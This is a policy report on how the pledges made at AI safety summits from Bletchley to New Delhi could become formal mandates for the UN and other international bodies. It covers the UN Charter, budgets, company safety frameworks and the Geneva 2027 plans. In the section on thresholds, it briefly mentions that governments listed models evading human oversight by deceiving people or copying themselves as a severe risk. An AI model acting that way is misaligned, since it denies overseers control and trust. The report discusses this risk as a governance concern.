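# Turning AI Safety Commitments into Mandates for the United Nations and Other International Organisations

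## What a mandate is and who can hold one

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by states or companies to reduce serious harm from advanced AI, and it is usually not legally binding. Governments and companies have made many such promises at a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park, in the United Kingdom, in 2023. If a promise calls for continuing work, such as developing testing methods that several countries can share or keeping a register of incidents, another body has to employ people to do it, because a summit has no staff after it ends. The usual candidates are international organisations such as the United Nations. These organisations act on mandates, which are decisions by their member states that authorise or instruct them to do something.

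The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a commitment without a mandate. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counted it as the fourth global AI summit, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), the participants called for further international cooperation. On secure and trusted AI, they recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. This language barely addresses risk. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, which they called voluntary and non-binding. They ended by looking forward to "continued cooperation for translating these aspirations into concrete actions".

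The summit participants named no organisation to run the Commons and specified no funding or date, so the declaration gave no international organisation a new duty, despite wide support. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 89 endorsers, including the United States, China and Russia (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives the number as 91). One of the 89 is a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Endorsing the declaration gave the Fund no new task, because the participants assigned it none and it takes its instructions from its own members.

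### Four ingredients

The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), a report by Secretary-General António Guterres to member states, gives a working definition of a mandate as "a request or directive for action" by the UN's staff or another implementing body. It must come from the UN Charter or from a resolution or decision of an intergovernmental organ, meaning one whose members are governments. Speeches and expert reports are not mandates, although an expert committee's recommendations can become mandates once the General Assembly adopts them. UN officials also use the word for the document that contains the request, so counts of mandates can differ depending on the meaning used, since one resolution may contain a dozen separate requests.

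The definition covers an authority and an instruction, but getting the work done also requires money and a duty to report.

The authority to issue a mandate belongs to whoever directs the organisation. More than 20 intergovernmental bodies issue mandates across the UN system, and Guterres stressed that only member states may create, change or end mandates, while UN officials carry them out. An official's support for a summit declaration therefore does not make it a mandate.

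An instruction needs an addressee and a task. In UN resolutions, "requests the Secretary-General" is the usual way to give him an order, whereas "encourages" leaves the addressee a choice. Nearly half of the mandates now in use contain at least one instruction to a named body. Guterres regards this as a problem, because member states may pick a body that lacks the staff or the skill, and he would like them to leave him more freedom to assign the work. He has an interest in the matter, since he would gain that freedom. There is also an opposite danger. Where member states have not settled who does what, several offices can claim the same task and none need answer for it. His own figures point to this danger, since in the UN's development work about half of the mandates in the programme budget are cited by more than one body as grounds for its own activities, though Guterres notes that such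 overlap can be deliberate and useful.

Many mandates do not come with enough money to carry them out. The UN's regular budget, which all members must pay into, has hardly grown since 2020. Yet in more than 15 per cent of its resolutions in 2024, the General Assembly asked for new activities "within existing resources", meaning with no new money. Such resolutions are over four times as common as in 2000. An earlier Secretary-General named the gap between mandates and resources as a main problem in 2006, and Guterres concedes that it has widened.

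Voluntary contributions made up about 80 per cent of the UN system's funds in 2023 (about 40 per cent for the Secretariat, the UN's own staff and departments), and donors earmarked over 85 per cent of that voluntary money for purposes of their choosing. Donors therefore have a large say in which mandates are carried out. A government that wants an organisation to work on AI safety can win the vote and still see little work done if nobody funds it.

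The duty to report requires the organisation to account to its members for what it did. About 55 per cent of active mandates include one. Of the four ingredients, it is the easiest to write into a text and probably the easiest to satisfy without achieving much. The Secretariat published more than 1,100 reports in 2024, and nearly 65 per cent of them had fewer than 2,000 downloads. Guterres rightly warns that downloads alone do not prove a report useless, since a report read by forty delegates before a vote may matter a good deal. Reporting also does not replace review. More than 85 per cent of active mandates have no instructions on when member states should re-examine or end them, so an organisation can report for decades without members ever reviewing whether the work should continue.

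If the General Assembly had wanted the Trusted AI Commons, it could have adopted a resolution requesting the Secretary-General to maintain a public collection of AI testing methods and to report on its use at the next session. It could also have approved funds for two posts. The Commons would then have had an authority behind it (the Assembly), an instruction addressed to a specific official, funding and a reporting deadline. It might still have been poor, but unlike readers of the New Delhi text, delegates would have known whom to ask about it.

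A mandate that lacks an ingredient can still be of some use. An organisation with authority but no instruction may act if it wishes. If it has an instruction but no money, it will probably do a smaller version of the task with existing staff. A donor's grant alone can start work quickly, provided that an existing mandate covers the work.

### Who gives mandates and who receives them

The convening body is the host government, group of governments or UN organ that calls a summit and issues its outcome. It is often a different body from the one that could do the work. The table sorts the main kinds of body by who directs them and whether they have staff.

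| Kind of body | Examples | Who directs it | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN organs that issue mandates | General Assembly, Security Council, Economic and Social Council | The governments that sit in it | None of its own; the Secretariat serves it |
| UN Secretariat | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) | The Secretary-General, under mandates from the UN organs | Yes |
| Funds and programmes | UN Development Programme (UNDP), UNICEF | The General Assembly and an executive board of governments | Yes |
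| Specialised agencies | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO | Its own member states, through its own governing body | Yes |
| Organisations outside the UN system | OECD, International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Its own members | Yes |
| Informal groups | G7, G20, the AI summits | The participating governments, one of them as host or president | None |

Three of the six principal organs established by the UN Charter, together with the committees and councils beneath them, issue the mandates relevant to this report. The General Assembly includes all 193 member states, deals with almost any subject and controls the budget. The Security Council has 15 members and deals with peace and security. The Economic and Social Council has 54 members and deals with economic, social and development questions. The Secretariat, the fourth principal organ, receives mandates. The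 other two, the International Court of Justice and the dormant Trusteeship Council, have no role here.

Drafters of UN resolutions commonly address their requests to the Secretary-General, who heads the Secretariat. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and any request he has not completed by then passes to a successor, who may give it a different priority. In the Security Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan, still faced opposition from two permanent members, either of which could veto her, according to the leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

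The General Assembly created the UN's funds and programmes and can instruct them. UNDP, for instance, runs development projects and advises governments in most poorer countries. It depends on voluntary contributions, so an instruction from the Assembly does not come with a budget.

Specialised agencies are separate organisations, each with its own treaty, membership, budget and governing body, the assembly or council in which its members decide what it will do. ITU, which coordinates radio spectrum and telecommunications standards, answers to its members through their conferences and council. UNESCO, which works on education, science and culture, answers to a different set of delegates, often from different ministries of the same governments. Each agency is linked to the UN by an agreement between the two organisations. In the advance text of the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation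 Review* (2025), Guterres wrote that the UN's principal organs "may" address such bodies, which is more careful wording than "instruct". A few other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, have similar independence but are called related organisations.

The closest thing these heads have to a shared forum is the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), which the Secretary-General chairs. In March 2026, in resolution 80/251, the General Assembly asked him, partly in his role as chair, to help coordinate and assign the implementation of mandates across the system. According to the copy posted in *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026), any such assignment must be consistent with the decisions of the organs that issued the mandates. The Secretary-General can therefore broker a division of labour among the agencies, but their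 members make the final decision.

The same pattern holds outside the UN system, though the members differ. Governments direct the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries that has published principles on AI, through its council. The idea of a mandate applies more loosely to standards bodies. ISO's members are national standards institutes, some of them private, and the equivalent of a mandate is a vote by those members to start work on a new standard. If a foreign minister promises at a summit that "international standards" will follow, other people decide whether they do.

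The G7, the G20 and the AI summits cannot hold a mandate because they have no organisation to receive one. They have no treaty of their own and no permanent secretariat. Officials of the country in the chair prepare the meetings, draft the outcome and follow up on its delivery until another country takes over. These groups can, however, move quickly and bring together the governments and companies whose promises matter.

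### How many mandates there are

Officials and journalists often quote three figures for the scale of the UN's obligations: 40,000 mandates, 400 intergovernmental bodies and 27,000 meetings a year. *A mandate for change* (UN News, 2025) gives all three, but only the number of meetings exactly matches the Secretary-General's own report.

The 40,000 figure is a historical total. Since 1946 the General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and their subsidiary organs have issued mandates through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements. UN News called all of these "active". Guterres uses the word only for the nearly 4,000 documents that the Secretariat's departments and related entities cite in their current budgets to justify their work. The United Nations' *UN Mandate Source Registry*, a public database built for the same reform, counts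 3,959 of them, cited by 109 UN entities. Both figures count documents, and the number of individual tasks in them must be considerably higher.

According to the report, more than 240 bodies need the Secretariat's support. Guterres repeated the figure of 240 when he briefed member states, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Presents More-Focused, Digital-Driven ‘Life-Cycle’ Approach to Improve UN Mandate Implementation*. The figure of 400 may come from a wider count that includes bodies with other secretariats, but UN News did not explain it, and 240 is the safer number. The 27,000 meetings took place in 2024. Together with the reports, they cost the Secretariat more than $360 million in direct expenses such as translation and editing, over a tenth of the regular budget.

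An AI safety mandate that creates a new body would not be unusual, since member states set up more than 60 bodies in about a decade and closed more than 50. Getting attention for a new body is harder, because the regular budget pays for hundreds of programmes and subprogrammes, some with as few as three staff. A new task "within existing resources" could easily be assigned to a unit of that size, which already has other mandates to serve.

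### From a promise to a task

Guterres divides the life of a mandate into creation, delivery and review. A summit commitment has further to travel, because it starts outside the organisation that is to carry it out. Roughly in order, these things have to happen:

1. Somebody sorts the promises in the declaration. Many ask nothing of any organisation, and the governments or companies that made them may already have delivered some of the rest.
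2. The drafters establish what the convening body may order, and whom it may order to do it.
3. They find out how much the Secretary-General can start under the authority of the office, without waiting for a new decision.
4. For an organisation that the UN cannot instruct, a member state takes the request to that organisation's own governing body and finds a majority or a consensus there.
5. The drafters write the text, with an addressee, a task, a date and a report, and the members find the money.
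6. Where several organisations share the task, they settle who does which part and who coordinates.
7. The organisations report back, and their members decide whether to continue the work, change it or end it.

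## Sorting the commitments: who promised what, and what was delivered

Most sentences in a summit declaration don't assign anyone a task. To find the few that could become a mandate, a drafter can ask five questions about each promise: who is to act, what the verb is, whether there is a date, whether there is money, and whether the signatories named an organisation to do the work.

The verb is the part of a commitment to read most closely. Signatories who write "will", "undertake" or "commit" have promised to do something, even if no court would enforce it. Those who write "plan to" can still change their plans. Those who write "resolve to support" are offering to help with work that someone else may not have started, and those who write "recognise", "welcome" or "note" promise nothing.

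In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union resolved to support an international network of scientific research on the safety of frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models. That promise names the parties but commits them only to "support" the network, without a deadline or a specific result. Six months later, in Seoul, sixteen companies undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. Because this promise specified a public document and a deadline, anyone could check online which companies had kept it when the Paris summit opened.

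A promise that does well on all five questions may still be trivial. A drafter can use the questions only to judge whether anybody would notice if the promise failed.

The table applies them to the main promises of the four summits. "None" means the participants gave no date, sum or name when they made the promise, though some of them found money elsewhere.

| Summit and promise | Who is to act | Verb | Date | Money | Organisation named |
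|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley 2023: research network | 28 countries and the EU | "resolve to support" | None | None | None |
| Bletchley 2023: report on the state of the science | The UK and the chair it chose | "has commissioned" | Before the next summit | UK supplies the secretariat | No international one |
| Bletchley 2023: testing of new models | Ten countries and the EU, with leading companies | "plan to" | None | None in common | UK AI Safety Institute, for the UK's share |
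| Seoul 2024: network of institutes | Ten countries and the EU | "shared ambition to develop" | None | None | None |
| Seoul 2024: thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | "plan to" | Proposals before Paris | None | None |
| Seoul 2024: company safety frameworks | 16 companies, later 20 | "undertake", "will" | Before Paris | Each company's own | None |
| Paris 2025: platform for public-interest AI | Its founding members | "have launched" | Already begun | None | The platform itself |
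| Paris 2025: observatory on AI and energy | International Energy Agency | will launch | 10 April 2025 | None | International Energy Agency |
| Paris 2025: coalition on sustainable AI | France, UNEP and ITU | will encourage | None | None | UNEP and ITU |
| New Delhi 2026: Trusted AI Commons | Nobody | recognised | None | None | None |

The last column is nearly empty. The Bletchley signatories used the phrase "existing international fora" four times without naming any. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) lists the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI as places to engage with, but gives none of them a task.

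The work that international organisations took on around the Paris summit concerned energy and the environment. Climate Action reported that Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, announced the observatory there. It was to collect data on AI's electricity needs. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and ITU led the coalition, which, according to UNEP, brings companies and governments together on AI's environmental effects. In both cases the organisation already worked on the subject, so its existing mandate presumably covered the extra task. Nobody gave an international organisation a safety task in the same way.

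The participants limited the Paris text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), to civil uses of AI and noted that earlier summits had done the same. A mandate on military AI would therefore need a different starting point. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. ThePrint counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories when the hosts released the statement; Climate Action later counted 61 countries.

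Both absentees returned a year later and adopted the New Delhi declaration, as Bhavsar reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The text probably gained signatures partly because it asked for so little, though governments also had other reasons to sign, including relations with India.

The host had circulated the text in advance. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that a revised draft reached EU delegations with the number of countries left blank. Anyone who wants a summit text to name an organisation has to get the name in while the text is being drafted, since ministers who attend for two days are unlikely to add one.

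### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest success of the series. It began with a one-page statement from the host, the UK government, titled *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK had already commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. Representatives of the participating countries would advise him, and the UK would provide the staff. Bengio's team was to summarise existing research, without making policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit.

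The report came out on schedule. According to the UK government's page on it, an interim version was published in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and Bengio's team presented the full report in Paris in February 2025. The UK government, which sponsored the report, also says there that neither industry nor governments influenced the content, an assurance that the narrow remit made easier to honour. A second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

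Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) continues to support the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The report names Bengio as chair and AISI as coordinator. This arrangement has survived a change of government in London.

So a summit promise can produce years of useful work with no mandate from any international organisation. This one had a person in charge, a paid staff and a deadline, which the other Bletchley promises lacked. But all of the work depends on the British government. If ministers cut the funding, the other countries would have no right to object and no duty to carry on. Those countries may also care less than they did in 2023, because the General Assembly has since created the AI Panel, a scientific body with its own mandate.

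### Testing and the network of institutes

The promise on testing was vaguer. At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU met a group of leading AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's record of the outcome. Governments would "plan to" share test results and work towards common methods, and would invest in their own testing "depending on their circumstances". The UK went further than anyone else and launched an AI Safety Institute the same day to have tests ready for the next generation of models.

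In the chair's statement from Bletchley, no company promises to give governments access to its models, although many people left the summit believing that the companies had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to such testing had not yet given the British institute what it expected. It was hard to call any of them late because no date or procedure had been written down.

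At Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU tried to connect their institutes. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They said only that the steps "may include" joint evaluations, shared data sets, information about the risks of particular models, and the monitoring of harms and incidents, and they made nobody responsible for any of them.

The network did form, and its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its main joint product has been a series of testing exercises in which several institutes run the same evaluations on the same system and compare results. These exercises are necessary because two laboratories can easily get different answers from one model by wording the questions differently.

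The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

The change is partly relabelling, since the institutes still test models for dangerous capabilities. But the new name covers only part of what the leaders described at Seoul. It includes measurement and evaluation, but not incident monitoring or any role in judging whether a risk is acceptable. The members could make this change by agreement among themselves because the network has no treaty or governing body, and each government pays for its own institute. A government that loses interest can also send fewer people.

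### The thresholds that governments meant to set

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe without proper safeguards. The dangers they named included models that help a non-state group build chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the signatories in Paris set no thresholds.

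Nothing may have happened because no office was responsible for writing a first draft, or because governments disagreed about how much risk to accept and did not say so publicly. If the obstacle was the missing office, a mandate with two or three posts would have helped. If it was disagreement, the same mandate would have paid for meetings and a report full of disputed text in square brackets. The published record does not settle which explanation is right, but the Paris summit came only nine months after Seoul, and a process without staff would have struggled in that time even if governments had agreed.

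China would have been another difficulty. It signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not take part in the summit's session on testing, and it is on neither list of Seoul signatories.

In the meantime the companies wrote their own thresholds.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a copy, held in the policy archive AGORA, of the text the sixteen companies agreed to. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, along with China's Zhipu, France's Mistral and firms from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it handles severe risks. In it, the company would set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the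 risks below those thresholds.

Two rules make the text more useful than it looks: a reader should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company that changes its approach must publish its reasons.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty companies.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's companion page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six companies as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs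 on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores.

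These figures are not a measure of compliance with Seoul, though people sometimes quote them that way. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies signed, and they come from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos and others; Campos is also a co-author of the assessment. It covers what companies have written down, and a company might do better or worse in practice. Three of the detailed findings do bear directly on the Seoul text, however:

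- All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. An outsider cannot tell when a model has crossed a line like that.
- Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification, although they had promised to give reasons.
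- On stopping development, most used phrases such as "may consider", and it was often unclear who would decide.

The last of these has since got worse. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter regulation, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The resulting *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they came near a dangerous threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. This comes close to reversing the strongest sentence in the Seoul text, in which each company's duty not to deploy an unsafe model did not depend on anyone else.

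The panel's grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F, according to the institute's two-page summary. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI and Mistral had signed at Seoul, unlike DeepSeek. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, had still not published a framework more than two years after promising one. The grades are partly subjective, since each expert chose the weights, and the institute keeps individual marks confidential. The finding about weakened pledges is easier to check because the old and new documents are public.

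Checking takes patience, though. METR's *Published company policies* holds nine versions of Anthropic's framework alone, five of them from February 2026 onwards.

No public authority is responsible for checking what was promised against what was delivered. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is still the official page, but its last recorded update added the four late signatories. METR keeps the archive of frameworks. Two campaigning or research groups grade the companies, each by its own criteria. Any of these groups could stop next year for lack of a grant.

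### The promises of 2026

Companies made two further sets of promises in September 2026, neither of them through an international organisation.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

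Anthropic started by letting evaluators in, which a company can decide to do alone. A company cannot coordinate an industry or arrange cooperation between governments by itself, so Amodei could only propose those two steps.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on what they called super intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable (*'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

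Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord has the backing of a government that has said it will put a person in charge. Its reach is much narrower, though, because all six companies are American and the person in charge will answer to the President. Governments such as Kenya's or Brazil's, whose citizens use the same models, get no report and have nobody to ask. It is too early to say whether the companies will keep either promise.

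### Which promises need a mandate

Most of these cases can be sorted by asking whether one party could deliver the promise if everybody else did nothing. If so, the promise does not need an international mandate, though a mandate might have other merits.

| Promise | What is enough to deliver it | What an international mandate could add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | A company decision, backed by national law | Comparison between companies under different laws |
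| Let outside evaluators in | A company decision | A way to share findings with other governments |
| Build a national testing institute | A national budget | Help for countries that cannot afford one |
| Summarise the science | One willing host with money | Continuity, and a say for countries that do not pay |
| Agree thresholds for severe risk | A joint decision by governments | A forum and staff to prepare the decision |
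| Keep a shared register of incidents | A permanent office that several governments trust | Most of what the task requires |
| Coordinate the pace of development | Agreement among competitors and their governments | A neutral place to verify it, if they ever agree |

Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that already incorporate safety frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice that obliges them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and may fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The deadlines seem to have had an effect. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies, which had already made the Seoul promise, published or updated fuller frameworks as the EU and American dates approached.

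A drafter who wants companies to write better frameworks should probably talk to legislators in the EU and California before the UN, because an international organisation cannot fine a company. It can at most ask for reports and publish them, which is roughly what the OECD does for the G7's code of conduct on AI.

Leaving everything to national law has a drawback, though, because a law covers only the companies within its reach, and the weaker performers on the list are in several jurisdictions. The institute's panel noted that the ratings of Chinese developers without a published framework largely reflected Chinese regulation. Comparing those companies with American ones on the same questions requires an office that both governments will answer, and neither the Californian attorney general nor the EU's AI Office is an obvious candidate.

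The case for a mandate is strongest in the rows for thresholds and incidents. An international incident register needs more than one country to take part. At Seoul, governments listed incident monitoring as a possible step but did not say what counts as an incident, who would receive the reports, or who would pay the people who read them. These are ordinary administrative questions, but a summit cannot answer them because it has no staff.

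The scientific report is an in-between case. It did not need a mandate to begin, and it might well have been slower and blander with one, because governments would have argued over who should write it. A mandate would protect the report if its host lost interest. How much that protection matters depends on whether another country would step in, which is debatable.

### What Switzerland has announced for 2027

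The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. In New Delhi, Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced his country's offer to host it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). It will be held at the Palexpo exhibition centre, back to back with AI for Good, ITU's annual event on uses of AI, as NDTV reported in *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*.

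The Swiss government's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. It has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate for the 2027 AI summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

The most interesting announcement for a mandate is that Swiss officials want to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance, building on the results of the four earlier summits, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). The Federal Council, the country's executive, hopes for partnerships, specific projects and joint roadmaps that last beyond the event, as Blick reported in *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. No earlier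 host made follow-up so central to its plans. The Swiss have not said who would run these processes. Companies and civil society groups would presumably take part, since minister Albert Rösti called for AI governance to be "genuinely multi-stakeholder", according to the headline of Swissinfo's July 2026 report. He was speaking at the first meeting of the AI Dialogue, the UN's new forum on AI governance.

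The Confederation expects to spend about 6 million Swiss francs on organising the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). To save money, it will not hold a meeting of heads of state and government. It also wants private companies to contribute, but has said that sponsors must not gain undue influence. In September, Rösti was still confident of success despite the small budget, Netzwoche reported in *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

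The answers to the five questions are mixed so far. There is an actor and a date for the event, but the announced money covers only the summit, not any follow-up. ITU will be next door, but it has its own programme and its own members to satisfy. The absence of presidents and prime ministers may help a little, since officials would have more time for the text, but it also means that nobody in the room can overrule a reluctant ministry.

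The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after that, in 2028. If the Swiss hosts leave any follow-up to their own organising team, another body will therefore have to take it over within about a year.

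## What the body that convenes a summit may order

The host of an AI summit held outside the UN cannot order an international organisation to do anything. That was true of Britain at Bletchley Park and India in New Delhi, and will be true of Switzerland in 2027. UN organs can give some orders, but how much they can require depends on which organ issues the order and who receives it.

| Convening body | To the UN Secretariat | To specialised agencies | To governments |
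|---|---|---|---|
| Summit outside the UN | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing beyond what they promise |
| General Assembly | Instructions | Recommendations | Recommendations, plus a duty to pay their share of the budget |
| Economic and Social Council | Instructions | Recommendations and requests for reports | Recommendations |
| Security Council | Instructions | Requests; it can also bind the agencies' member states | Binding decisions, if it finds a threat to peace |
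| An agency's own governing body | Nothing | Instructions to that agency only | Whatever the agency's treaty allows |

### Summits outside the UN

A summit is outside an organisation's agreed procedures, even if the participants are presidents and all their countries are members. Their governments have to make the request again in the organisation's governing body, where all the other members also have a say.

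The governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, at most 88 of them, may not have enough votes to pass a resolution in the United Nations General Assembly. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, the Assembly decides ordinary questions by a majority of the members present and voting, and budgetary questions by two-thirds. If all 193 members vote, an ordinary resolution needs 97 votes and a budgetary one needs 129. Even if every endorser voted in favour, they would be at least nine votes short of the first threshold and 41 short of the second. Abstentions lower both thresholds, and the Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote, but only when no member insists on one.

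Summit participants can still make the next step easier by agreeing the wording of the request, naming the government that will propose it and pledging money for the work. If the General Assembly convenes the summit itself, it can adopt the outcome as its own resolution, as it did with the Global Digital Compact in 2024. Any instructions in the text then become mandates.

### The General Assembly and its own machinery

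Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to governments or the Security Council. Article 13 requires it to start studies and make recommendations on international cooperation, including in the economic, social, educational and health fields, and on the development of international law. AI safety fits under these headings. But recommendations do not bind governments, so a government that ignored an Assembly request to report serious AI incidents would break no rule.

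The General Assembly has much more power over the UN itself. Under Article 22 it may create whatever subsidiary organs it needs and give them tasks. Under Article 17 it approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, who must then pay. Article 98 obliges the Secretary-General to perform the functions that the Assembly entrusts to him. *Certain Expenses of U.N* (1962), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, notes this obligation and describes the Assembly's powers as "not merely hortatory".

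If the Assembly set up an office to test frontier models, it could have the Secretary-General hire the staff, pay them from the regular budget and require a report every year. It could not make the United States or China admit the staff. According to the same opinion, the Assembly may create bodies to investigate, observe and supervise, but their use depends on the consent of the states concerned. The Assembly also has no authority over private companies, so a developer would give the office access only if it wanted to or if its own government required it.

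The Economic and Social Council works in the same fields under the Assembly's authority, as Article 60 provides. Article 62 lets it commission studies and make recommendations. Under Article 66 it helps carry out the Assembly's recommendations and, with the Assembly's approval, may perform services that governments or agencies request. A drafter who already has enough support in the Assembly gains little by starting in the Council.

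### What the UN can ask of a specialised agency

The Charter's articles on specialised agencies provide for recommendations, not orders. Article 57 provides for formal links between these agencies and the UN. Article 63 lets the Economic and Social Council negotiate an agreement with each agency, subject to the Assembly's approval, and coordinate the agencies' work through consultation and recommendations. Under Article 58, the UN makes recommendations for coordinating their policies. Even on money, the Assembly may only examine an agency's administrative budget and recommend changes to it (Article 17).

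The agreements give these recommendations some practical force. Under Article IV of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Agreement between the United Nations and the International Telecommunications Union* (1947), ITU agrees to submit all formal UN recommendations to its own appropriate organ as soon as possible, "for such action as may seem proper". ITU's members decide what action, if any, is proper. But ITU must consult the UN on request and report in due course on what it or its members did.

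Two other clauses in the draft may be more useful to a drafter. Article III obliges ITU, after any necessary consultation, to put items that the UN proposes on the agenda of its conferences. Article V obliges ITU to comply "to the fullest extent practicable" with UN requests for special reports, studies or information. If the Assembly wants to know which network operators have seen AI systems behave unexpectedly, it should request a study from ITU rather than recommend a programme, which ITU can turn down far more easily.

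Other agencies' agreements have different terms. The Economic and Social Council stated in 1947 that ITU's agreement should not be a precedent, because special circumstances had kept it from matching the others more closely. A drafter therefore has to read the agreement of each agency the mandate will mention.

Under Article 64, the Economic and Social Council may also arrange for agencies to report on what they have done about its recommendations and the Assembly's, and it may pass its comments to the Assembly. The Council can therefore make an agency that declines a task explain itself in public.

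The agencies' independence is a good reason not to give them orders. Under UNESCO's constitution (FCDO, 1946), its General Conference decides on programmes that its Executive Board has drawn up. An agency's membership can also differ from the UN's. ITU can admit a state that does not belong to the UN if two-thirds of ITU's members approve (*2011. évi XLV. törvény*, 2011, a Hungarian statute that reproduces the ITU constitution). It would be hard to justify binding such a state through an Assembly in which it has no vote.

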